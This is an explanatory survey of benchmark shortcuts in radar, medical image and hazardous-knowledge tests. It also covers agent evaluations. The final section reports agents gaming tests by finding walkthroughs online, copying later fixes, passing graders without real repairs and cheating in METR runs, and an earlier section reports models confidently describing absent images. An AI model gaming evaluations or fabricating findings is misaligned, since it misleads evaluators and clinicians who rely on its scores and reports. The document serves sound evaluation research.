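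Shaya proposes a rule that doesn't require a better network. A fielded system usually knows the viewing angle of each new image and of the images in its library. For each candidate vehicle type, it can calculate the difference in angle between the new image and the nearest library image, and send the new image to a human analyst when the difference is large.

The rule depends on which types count as candidates. If the system checks only the type the network has named, the rule will miss most of the errors it is meant to catch. For example, the network labels the bus at 60° "truck", and the library has trucks at 60°, so the gap is zero. Checking the network's top few choices may not help, because the network may rank the missing types low. Checking every type that could be present would catch the error, but with ten types missing at 60°, it would send every image at that angle to an analyst.

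A suitable threshold is also hard to choose, because the same 15° gap left accuracy at about 72% for one pair of angles and 42% for another. And the rule doesn't help with a vehicle that isn't in the library at any angle.

Analysts also need extensive training to read such images, and Shaya did not test whether they identify vehicles at unfamiliar angles better than the networks do.

Filling the gaps with simulated images would reduce the need to defer. In *Improving SAR ATR Using Synthetic Data via Transfer Learning*, Raeker, Hill and colleagues tested a network on five MSTAR types. It scored 64.4% after training on simulated images, 77.2% after training on about 45 measured ones, and 90.6% after training on both in turn. But if only the missing types have simulated images at 60°, a network could learn to use the look of a simulated image as a cue to type. Real images would lack that look,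 which could again make the network less likely to identify the missing types.

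## Medical images: diagnoses from hospital marks and answers without the image

A hospital can be a shortcut in a medical dataset, as a patch of grass is in MSTAR. If most X-rays that show a disease come from one hospital and most X-rays without it come from another, a network can score well by recognising the hospital. A further problem is that frontier models often answer questions about medical images correctly without being given the image.

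### COVID-19 from the edges of an X-ray

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained their own in the same way to find out what such networks had learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). Their 408 positive images came from a public repository that had gathered them from scientific papers and websites, while the 112,120 negative images came from a single US hospital. A network could therefore infer the diagnosis from any consistent difference between the two sources, even in the lettering.

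On X-rays from hospitals in Valencia, Spain, the networks lost half their predictive performance. Simpler networks did no better. Counting patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in the X-ray didn't help either, so differing definitions of "positive" don't explain the loss. Networks trained on the Valencia images also did badly on X-rays from elsewhere, although both their positive and negative training images came from one region.

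Heat maps showed that the networks sometimes responded to the lungs, but also to the image borders and, frequently, to laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the body is which. Because heat maps are weak evidence, DeGrave and colleagues also altered the images. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. At most four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. In another X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. These are single examples, so they show how strongly the networks could react to such cues but not how often the cues determined the answer.

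Testing on images from another hospital removes only the cues that differ between hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that in images from new hospitals, networks could still recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from the front or the back. If either is linked to COVID-19 at both the training and test hospitals, relying on it also raises a network's score in the outside test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

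Networks built to detect one kind of cue can check a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic system on it. Using this method, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A clean result applies only to the cues the detectors can recognise.

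### Ranking patients by hospital alone

Two years earlier, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, had measured how well a classifier could detect pneumonia from the patient's hospital alone, without the X-ray. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

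The data used by Zech and colleagues included 42,396 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of them with pneumonia, and 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 1.2% of them with pneumonia. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of those without it came from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH X-ray would therefore correctly order a random pair, one with pneumonia and one without, with probability 0.91 × 0.80 = 0.73. Another 25% of pairs come from the same hospital and count as half right, which brings the total to about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test set.

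A network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. The single-hospital scores better estimate how well it read the X-rays, because the network can't use the hospital to rank patients who all come from the same one.

Other networks identified the hospital in more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two sites. To test whether pneumonia networks used this information, Zech and colleagues drew new training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied only how common pneumonia was at each. With equal rates, the networks did about as well at a third hospital system, in Indiana, as at the first two. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the networks scored higher on new patients from those hospitals, but not on patients from Indiana. This result is stronger evidence that networks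 use the hospital to predict pneumonia than the fact that they can recognise it, because the experiment changed only the link between hospital and disease.

### Frontier models without the image

Frontier models aren't trained on a single hospital's X-rays, so the controls are different. The usual one is to ask the question without the image, like the background-only tests in radar. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Microsoft did this with quiz cases from two medical journals, JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). Each case pairs a short text with one or more images and offers several answers. The researchers also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed needed the image. Often the only text in these questions was a request for the diagnosis. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the six models.

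| Model | JAMA, image | JAMA, no image | NEJM, image | NEJM, no image | 175 questions, image | 175 questions, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| o3 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 61.7 | 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 80.5 | 78.4 | 75.9 | 66.5 | 58.9 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 37.3 | 46.3 | 3.4 |

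Random guessing would score 20% on the 175 questions and about 25% on JAMA. Corrected for guessing, GPT-5's score on the 175 questions is 0.58 with the image and 0.22 without it, so it kept a little over a third of its score without the image, when the questions should have been unanswerable. GPT-4o's 3.4% is far below chance because it often refused to answer. Refusing is the right response to a missing image, but it was scored as an error, so GPT-4o's large drop doesn't prove that it used images more than the others did.

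In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on six benchmarks. They report how many questions each model answered correctly without images for three of them: MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medicine) and MMMU-Pro (30 academic subjects).

| Model | MicroVQA, images | MicroVQA, none | MedXpertQA-MM, images | MedXpertQA-MM, none | MMMU-Pro, images | MMMU-Pro, none |
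|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 65.5% | 43.9% | 76.0% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.2% | 68.0% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 77.8% | 37.9% | 81.0% | 44.6% |
| Chance | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 25% | 25% |

Asadi and colleagues report that models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images, across all six benchmarks and four models (the fourth was Claude Opus 4.5). That figure isn't corrected for guessing. VQA-RAD, another of their benchmarks, has 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 70% on these with the images would score about 50% by guessing at random without them, and so would "keep" 71% of its accuracy. On MedXpertQA-MM, correcting for chance lowers the share kept from 75% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 49% to 31% for Gemini 3 Pro.

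They also write that every model's score without images was higher than its gain from adding them. Their counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, where the images added 37 and 40 points. The scores without images are still well above chance in every case.

Asadi and colleagues asked models 200 questions about images they had not supplied. On average, each model confidently described the absent image more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, reported an acute stroke on a brain scan that did not exist. Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage. Its explanation looks like one based on a real image, so reading the model's reasoning doesn't reveal whether it used an image.

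### Separating text clues, base rates and memory

A model can answer correctly without the image because the text contains clues, because the answer is a common one, or because the question was in its training data. Removing the image leaves all three possibilities in place, so further tests are needed to tell them apart.

Researchers can measure how much text clues help by removing the question's text as well as the image. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen open-model configurations on six sets of medical questions. They averaged 62.6% with the full input, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the answer options. The question's text therefore added about 24 points to the score from the options alone.

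In a complementary test, *SurgCheck* (2026) kept the images and correct answers the same but reworded the questions, replacing the names of surgical instruments with "tool" and removing mentions of hands. Scores for identifying the surgical action and its target dropped sharply.

Base rates matter most when one answer dominates. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues asked eight open systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. The systems included MedGemma-27B-text, a medical language model that received no images. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, higher than every multimodal model that used the image. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. On 1,400 questions with a nearly even mix of answers, it scored 46.4%, while always answering "no" would have scored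 53.6%. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on patients with the finding and the accuracy on patients without it, exposes a tendency to favor one answer because a constant answer always scores 50%.

Even careful balancing may leave shortcuts in a benchmark. *NeuroQA* (2026), a benchmark of brain scans, balanced its "yes" and "no" answers, spread the correct options evenly across answer positions and removed question templates with one dominant answer. The best score without images was still 49.4%, compared with 39.5% for chance.

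Memorisation is the hardest source to isolate. Gu and colleagues shuffled the answer options of the 175 questions, which should hurt a model that has memorised the position of the correct answer. Without the image, GPT-5 fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, or ten questions. With the image, the same shuffling raised its score by 4.6 points, so changes of this size may be noise. Replacing all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions had a larger effect, lowering GPT-5's score without the image to 20.0%, exactly chance. If GPT-5 had memorised the correct diagnoses, it should still have picked them out. It seems to have relied on the original set of options, either by inferring which one the others were built around or by recognising the complete question.

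Asadi and colleagues ruled out memory of the test questions in a different way. They trained a small language model on 100,000 training questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of chest X-ray questions, with the images removed. The model had been released about nine months before the benchmark. On a held-out test set, it beat the average radiologist and all the frontier models they compared. Regularities shared by the training and test questions must have been enough to produce this score. As with a radar network trained only on grass, the result shows how well a model can score using shortcuts in the benchmark, but a frontier model may rely on them less.

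The instructions also affect how well a model answers without the image. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks in the table when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. A developer who asks a model to guess in order to screen out questions answerable without the image will therefore miss some of them.

To remedy this, Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that GPT-5.1 or either of the two Gemini models answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. But some of those correct answers must have been luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions. The filter also tends to keep questions whose text points to a wrong answer. On what remained of MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is below chance.

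### Swapping the image

Removing the image shows what a model does without one, which may differ from what it does when an image is present. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore replaced each X-ray with another patient's. Sometimes the new X-ray had the same correct answer and sometimes the opposite one. They counted how many of the model's originally correct answers changed and took the difference:

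swap score = % changed with the opposite answer − % changed with the same answer

A model scores 0 if it ignores the image or changes its answers at random. Gemma-4-26B changed 54% of its answers in the first case and 22% in the second, for a score of about 31. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15% and 14%, so its answers did not follow the finding. LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medicine, answered "yes" to every question.

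The experiment also revealed a weakness of image removal. When Lotfinia and colleagues showed the models a photograph of a cat in place of the X-ray, the three multimodal models that normally used the image answered "no" whenever they answered at all. They kept between 25% and 41% of their correct answers this way, without any clue in the text. (Gemma-4-26B usually declined, often with the words "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".)

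### Why training allows it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why ordinary training does little to discourage answers without the image. Training lowers a model's loss, a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. For question Q, image V and answer A, the best model that ignores the image has a higher average loss than the best model that uses it by

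H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer and I is the information that the image adds to the question. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If the text leaves the answer at 50-50, ignoring the image costs 1 bit per question. If the text already makes one answer 90% likely, it costs only 0.47 bits. And because ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, no example teaches the model to decline.

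Ahmed and colleagues supplied such examples by training models on each question with its proper image, a blank image and two wrong images, and rewarding them for declining in the last three cases. Across ten base models, the rate of mirages on invalid images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The training also made models sometimes decline when the image was valid. For one model trained four times, this happened in 3.5% to 25% of cases.

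### When context is legitimate evidence

Doctors routinely use age, symptoms and history, and a model can reasonably do the same. Wang and colleagues accept this, and they judge each cue in the context of the question. A chest tube in an X-ray may be what the model is asked about, or it may reveal a diagnosis that the model was supposed to find in the lungs.

The clinicians who worked with Gu and colleagues judged that most JAMA cases can be solved from the text, so GPT-5's score of 82.9% without images is evidence that it can reason about written cases, but not that it can read medical images. How much accuracy depends on the images can also vary within one set of exams. In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the images from Japanese licensing questions, and the accuracy of commercial models fell by 5.7 points on questions for physicians but by 39.8 points on questions for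 public health nurses.

It also matters whether the cue will still predict the disease where the system is used. Pneumonia was more common in Mount Sinai's X-rays, so knowing the hospital helped predict it in that data, but this couldn't distinguish between two patients in the same ward and could mislead at a third hospital. The style of a laterality marker is unrelated to the disease at any hospital.

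Even a medically sound cue can be a shortcut if the doctor already has it. Suppose a patient's fever and cough lead a doctor to put the odds of pneumonia at 3 to 1. The doctor gives a model the notes and the X-ray, and the model answers "pneumonia" from the notes alone. If the doctor treats this answer as independent evidence from the X-ray, favouring pneumonia by 4 to 1, the odds rise to 12 to 1, although the answer adds no new information.

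An evaluator can state what the score is supposed to show and then change one part of the case at a time. If the notes stay the same but a new X-ray calls for a different answer, a model that reads X-rays should change its answer. Wang and colleagues ran the converse test on 302 questions, removing or neutralising background details that were not needed for the diagnosis, such as a patient's occupation or travel. If a model then switches from the right answer to a wrong one, it had been relying on a detail it shouldn't have needed.

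### Stronger models

Stronger models seem to make better use of images, but they don't reliably stop using other cues. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro with images and lower without them on all three benchmarks for which Asadi and colleagues give counts. But without images, GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4o, partly because GPT-4o refused so often. A stronger model also has more medical knowledge and can infer more from the same text, so a higher score without the image doesn't mean it relies less on the image when it has one.

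Gu and colleagues ran a more informative test on 40 NEJM questions, replacing each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they took as a sign of brittle associations between images and answers. But a model that ignored the images would have repeated its old answers and scored at most 17%, so GPT-5 must have followed the new image in many cases. It did so more often than GPT-4o, which scored 41.7%. Some of the new images may also have been harder to read.

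The cues still affected newer models. When Wang and colleagues erased arrows, circles and similar marks from images in 200 questions, GPT-5.4-mini lost 3.6 points, about as much as Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small open model. The full GPT-5.4 was among the models hurt most by removing unneeded patient details. GPT-5.4 is the newest frontier model in any of these experiments, so they don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

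## WMDP: hazardous-knowledge questions answered from the options alone

Models can answer many questions about medical images without seeing the image. Researchers can run a similar check on a text-only test by removing the question and leaving only the answer options. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with the biology part of WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. All three models they tested chose the right answer at least half the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

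### What WMDP measures

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) describes the first version, which has 4,157 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The set cost more than $200,000. A public test about building weapons would itself help attackers, so the questions serve as a proxy and cover knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or forms part of hazardous knowledge.

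Developers use WMDP to estimate how much hazardous knowledge a model has, and researchers use it to check whether they have removed that knowledge. Li and colleagues expected low scores to be more informative than high ones, because a low-scoring model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a high-scoring one may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

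### Covering up the question

Suppose a test asks why bakers let dough rest, but the test-taker sees only the options: "to cool it", "to add salt", "to dry the crust" and "to give the yeast time to release gas, which stretches the gluten and makes the dough rise". Someone who has never baked would still have good reason to pick the last one, because question writers have to make the correct answer precise enough that nobody can dispute it, and they often put less work into the wrong ones.

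WMDP's biology questions have the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. They then gave three language models the options without the questions, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Corrected for guessing, Llama 3.3 scores 0.40 and the longest-option rule 0.28, so a rule that requires no biology gets about 70% of the best model's corrected score. Memorization of the test can't explain Llama 3.3's result, because the model's reported knowledge cutoff is December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

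All three models were right on 405 of the 1,273 biology questions, or 32%. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 180 questions, or 14% (0.547 × 0.514 × 0.501). The models mostly succeeded on the same questions, so something in the options of those questions points to the answer.

### Two repaired versions

O'Brien and colleagues built two cleaner tests from the biology questions. For the first, which they call the robust subset, they dropped the 405 questions and kept the other 868. Based on their counts, the three models' options-only accuracy on the remaining questions was about 34%, 29% and 27%, much closer to chance. These figures overstate the improvement, because the same three models were used to choose which questions to drop.

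A model trained to exploit the options might still find cues in the 868 questions. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to pick answers without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with ten options, it scored 23% before this training and 41% after. On GoldenSwag, a subset that other researchers had selected from an older benchmark to reduce its known flaws, the trained model scored 93%. A filter that only prompts a model can therefore leave many cues in place. Chandak and colleagues add that a model doesn't necessarily use such cues when it can also see the question. Background-only controls in radar have the same limit.

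The second repaired test removes the options from view. The model reads the question, and the researchers calculate how probable it finds each of the four answers as a continuation. They choose the answer with the highest

score = log(probability of the answer) / length of the answer

Dividing an answer's log-probability by its length matters because every extra word lowers the total probability. Suppose a model gives each word of a two-word answer a probability of 0.5 and each word of a four-word answer a probability of 0.6. The totals are 0.25 and 0.13, so without the division the short answer would win only because it is short. With it, the longer answer wins.

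This fill-in version has 1,076 questions. O'Brien and colleagues left out 197 that make no sense without the list of options, such as those where one option is "both A and C". The model can't compare the four answers, so it can't look for the longest or the odd one out. It could still favour an answer because it reads like careful scientific prose.

### What the repairs showed about filtered models

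*Deep Ignorance* studies open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Users can undo most safeguards on such models with a little extra training, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep hazardous knowledge out from the start. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, identical except for the training text. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, which was 8% to 9% of the documents. The weak filter added a second program that reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored some. The filtering did little or no harm to the models' general knowledge.

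The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each version of the biology test. The fill-in scores come from the conference version of the study, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026).

| Questions | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8 | 41.2 | 39.9 |
| The 405 answerable from the options | 73.3 | 56.8 | 49.1 |
| Robust subset (868) | 43.2 | 33.9 | 34.7 |
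| Fill-in version (1,076) | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |

On the full test, filtering appears partly successful. After correcting for guessing, the weakly filtered model keeps 58% of the unfiltered model's score and the strongly filtered one keeps 54%. Dropping the 405 questions lowers these figures only to 49% and 53%, but on the fill-in version the weakly filtered model keeps 16% and the strongly filtered one keeps nothing. Guessing on 1,076 questions would usually score within 2.6 percentage points of 25%, so both filtered models' results there are indistinguishable from guessing.

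EleutherAI, which led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, says in its summary that the best filters bring WMDP biology scores to nearly random. That holds for the fill-in version but not for the robust subset, where the filtered models remain 9 or 10 points above chance. The remaining points could come from cues that the three-model filter missed, or from faint knowledge that lets a model recognise an answer in a list but doesn't make it the most probable continuation. Running the options-only control on the filtered models would help separate these explanations.

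Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests doesn't seem to explain the filtered models' lower scores. O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice items screened for hazardous biology. Both gained about two points on the robust subset, so the gap between them stayed the same.

The format also affects comparisons between models. On the full test, Google's small Gemma-3 4B scored 61.0% and the unfiltered model scored 52.8%. On the fill-in version, they scored almost the same, 36.2% and 36.3%.

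### How a shortcut can hide a working safeguard

Besides overstating danger, a shortcut in WMDP can make a safeguard look less effective than it is. Suppose surface cues give away 30% of the questions, and a model knows the answers to half of the rest. Its chance-corrected score is

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.65

Now suppose a safeguard removes all of the relevant knowledge. The cues in the answer options remain, so the score falls only to 0.30, which is 46% of its original value. A researcher who trusted the test would conclude that the safeguard had removed only about half of the knowledge. A developer might then abandon a method that works, or prefer one that only trains the model to do badly on multiple-choice tests.

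Something like this may have happened when O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models. In one attack, they searched for small changes to a model's internal activity that made it answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes on the test. The attack was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, even against filtered models, but not on the fill-in version. They suspect that the attack had found a general way of doing well on multiple-choice tests. The multiple-choice results alone would have suggested that the filtered models had contained the biology knowledge all along.

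A low score can also be misleading, because the filtered models did much better on a similar test when the prompt included the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. Filtering is therefore a weaker safeguard when models can search the web, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the paper without the model's help.

### Inferring the missing question

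A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may have inferred the question rather than exploited a flaw. Given the options "carrot", "potato", "beetroot" and "tomato", a model might reason that three of these grow underground, guess that the question asks which one doesn't, and answer "tomato". If that was the question, the model inferred it correctly and answered from knowledge of vegetables. But if the question was which is the main ingredient of ketchup, the model got the right answer for an irrelevant reason.

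*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool meant to separate these cases. Three frontier models from late 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) see only the options, choose an answer and guess the original question. Another model compares that guess with the real question. The tool flags a shortcut only if the models chose the correct answer but guessed the wrong question. On TruthfulQA, a test of honesty, the models could answer 83% of the questions from the options, but the tool flagged only 6%. Balepur and colleagues conclude that options-only accuracy by itself exaggerates the problem. Removing the flagged questions from twelve benchmarks did not change the ranking of ten models.

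A test of hazardous knowledge should drop questions that a model answers by picking the longest option, since that takes no knowledge of the subject. But reconstructing a virology question from its four options and then answering it takes some knowledge of virology, so deleting that question would make the model look safer than it is.

WMDP isn't among the twelve benchmarks, but the filtered models provide some evidence about it. If surface cues alone had given away the answers to the 405 questions, filtering biology out of the training text should have had little effect on those scores. But the strong filter lowered the score on these questions by 24 points, compared with 9 on the robust subset, so the unfiltered model must have used biology knowledge to answer many of them. The filtered models still scored 49% and 57%, about double the chance level, so surface cues may well have helped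 too. The 405 are therefore probably a mixture, and the robust subset excludes some questions that do test biology.

BenchMarker also has weaknesses. In the vegetable example, the model does the same thing in both cases, but the tool flags only one. A model that has memorised the test may also recall the missing question from its options, which the tool would count as legitimate inference. This could happen with TruthfulQA, since Balepur and colleagues found 47% of its questions online. GPT-5, the judge they chose to compare real and guessed questions, also makes mistakes. It agreed with human annotators on 82% of 271 questions, while always answering "no shortcut" would have agreed on 64%.

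### TruthfulQA and its repairs

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. A shortcut here makes a model look more truthful than it is, and so safer, whereas a shortcut in WMDP makes it look more dangerous.

In the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, logic alone could rule out some options. Suppose the options are "It is made of oak", "It is made of wood" and "It is made of steel", and only one can be right. If "oak" were right, "wood" would be right too, so "oak" must be wrong. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), by the researcher Alex Turner, combined this rule with choosing the odd one out. Turner calculated that the two rules could reach 79.6% on a sample of 256 questions with the question hidden, compared with 22.4% for guessing. The 79.6% is theoretical and may be slightly too high. A language model applying the rules scored 66.6%.

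The benchmark's creators replied in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* that their tests in 2021 and 2022 suggested models weren't making significant use of such tricks, but that they couldn't rule this out for newer models. They released a version with two options per question, one true and one false, and tried to match the two in format and length. This removed the tricks that depend on several wrong answers, but not every difference in style. When Chandak and colleagues trained their small model on the new version's options, it scored 83%, where chance is 50%.

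*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) identified some of the remaining cues. It described each answer by six features, including its length, its number of negations and how much it hedges. A simple statistical classifier using only these features told true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy. The number of negations mattered most, and removing it lowered accuracy to 62.5%. The paper's project page reports that 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

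This is expected in a test about misconceptions, since "no" is often the correct reply to a popular myth, but the pattern is a poor guide to truth elsewhere. Namjoo and colleagues made a set of questions in which the false answers had the negations, hedges and extra length. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on TruthfulQA got 26.7% of them right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A cue that helped on the original test had become harmful, as with the radar networks that did better once the surroundings were hidden.

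Namjoo and colleagues then removed the pairs that most reinforced the six cues, until 476 of 790 remained and their classifier's accuracy had fallen to 52.2%. The same Llama classifier, trained on the smaller set, scored 45.0% on the reversed questions, which is better but still below chance. So either some cues survived or the classifier had learned very little about truth.

A more thorough remedy is to stop offering options. Chandak and colleagues use answer matching, in which the model writes its own answer and a second model checks whether it means the same as the reference answer. They tested this on mathematics problems, where a program can check whether an answer is correct. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, multiple-choice grading agreed with the program at 0.26, and answer matching at 0.97 even with a very small second model. Most of the errors in multiple-choice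 grading gave credit to a model that couldn't produce the answer unaided. Answer matching needs questions specific enough to have one recognisable answer, and some of WMDP's questions are not.

### Test scores and laboratory work

Even a WMDP score free of shortcuts would measure only what a model knows. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the biological-risk tests of eight AI companies. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg thought WMDP's questions often resemble a science quiz. They rated the Virology Capabilities Test higher because it asks about practical problems in laboratory procedures and is difficult even for experts. Virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in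 their own specialities.

By June 2025, models were scoring near the maximum on most of the public question sets, including WMDP. Ho and Berg interpreted these scores much as WMDP's creators did, treating a low score as reassuring and a high score as ambiguous. The tests barely cover manual laboratory skill or access to a suitable laboratory, two obstacles that sceptics stress. Ho and Berg nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's decision in 2025 to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The tests neither showed nor ruled out that the model could help an amateur make a weapon.

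A trial in a real laboratory avoids most of these problems. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models from mid-2025. Earlier hands-on studies had involved at most ten people. They preregistered the trial and had independent judges assess the results. AI help made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of laboratory tasks, although models of that generation were outscoring experts on written biology tests.

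Shortcuts in the written tests may explain some of this contrast, but there are other possible explanations. A novice may not know what to ask, may not recognise which part of an answer matters, or may understand the instructions and still contaminate the sample. A model can therefore have all the knowledge its score suggests and be of little use to a novice.

A result that isn't significant also doesn't mean that the effect is zero. If the novices were divided equally and half of those without AI would complete a task, AI help would have to raise the success rate by about 22 percentage points for a trial of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Before this trial's results appeared, Ho and Berg warned that such studies could overstate the help that models give if the tasks are too simple or the laboratory comes already equipped, and understate it if real attackers would have more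 time and determination than volunteers.

Neither kind of evidence settles what later models can do. A test on which models already score close to the maximum can't measure further improvement, so a model that barely helps a novice and one that helps a great deal could get the same score. The trial measured how particular models affected people with a particular amount of practice using them, and both the models and people's practice have changed since. Only new trials with newer models could update its result. Ho and Berg suggested that developers might run such studies regularly, perhaps every six months.

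## Hacking and software tests that agents pass by unintended routes

WMDP measures what a model knows, but evaluators can test hacking and programming ability more directly by giving a model a computer and a task. An agent, which is a model that uses software tools over many steps, can earn points in ways that a model answering written questions can't, such as looking up the answer during the test or interfering with the grading program. This can make a result almost impossible to interpret. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) estimated the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time as either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model had cheated.

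### How an agent evaluation works

An agent evaluation consists of a task, a set of tools, an environment and an automatic grader. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described a typical one in a case study of its hacking tests. Each model received written instructions and worked on an isolated Linux computer with five tools: a command line, Python, two programs for analysing compiled software, and one for submitting an answer. The model wrote a message that called a tool, read the output and wrote another, until it submitted the right answer or reached its text limit. AISI ran nine models ten times each on 71 tasks, which produced 6,390 logs of these messages, called transcripts, many longer than 10,000 words.

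These were capture-the-flag tasks, a format that comes from competitions for human hackers. The organisers hide a secret string of characters, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. Competitors find the weakness, exploit it and submit the flag. Grading is easy and exact because the grader only compares two strings, but the string is the same however the competitor obtained it.

Software tests have a similar weakness. SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used, consists of 500 past problem reports, known as issues, from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent edits the project's code, and the grader runs tests that a correct repair should pass. The grader doesn't check whether the agent worked out the repair or copied it.

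*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for trusting a benchmark score. An agent should be able to complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and the grader should report success if and only if the agent has completed the task.

Evaluations fail to meet these conditions in three main ways. The answer may be available to the agent, for example in a published walkthrough. The grader may accept something that isn't a solution. Or the agent may break the rules, for example by attacking a computer outside the task. These can overlap, since an agent that looks up a walkthrough against instructions also breaks the rules. The score is equally misleading whether or not the instructions forbid looking it up.

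### Walkthroughs found during Cybench runs

Cybench is a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from past competitions. Participants and organisers often publish their solutions once a competition is over. In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported that agents had found such walkthroughs online during tests at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. They also searched the records of two other tests for successes that the evaluators hadn't intended:

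| Test | How the agents succeeded | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found a flag or walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Found a newer version of the code that included the repair | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the grader's tests without a real repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version | Caused the required effect without using the specified security flaw | 4.8% |

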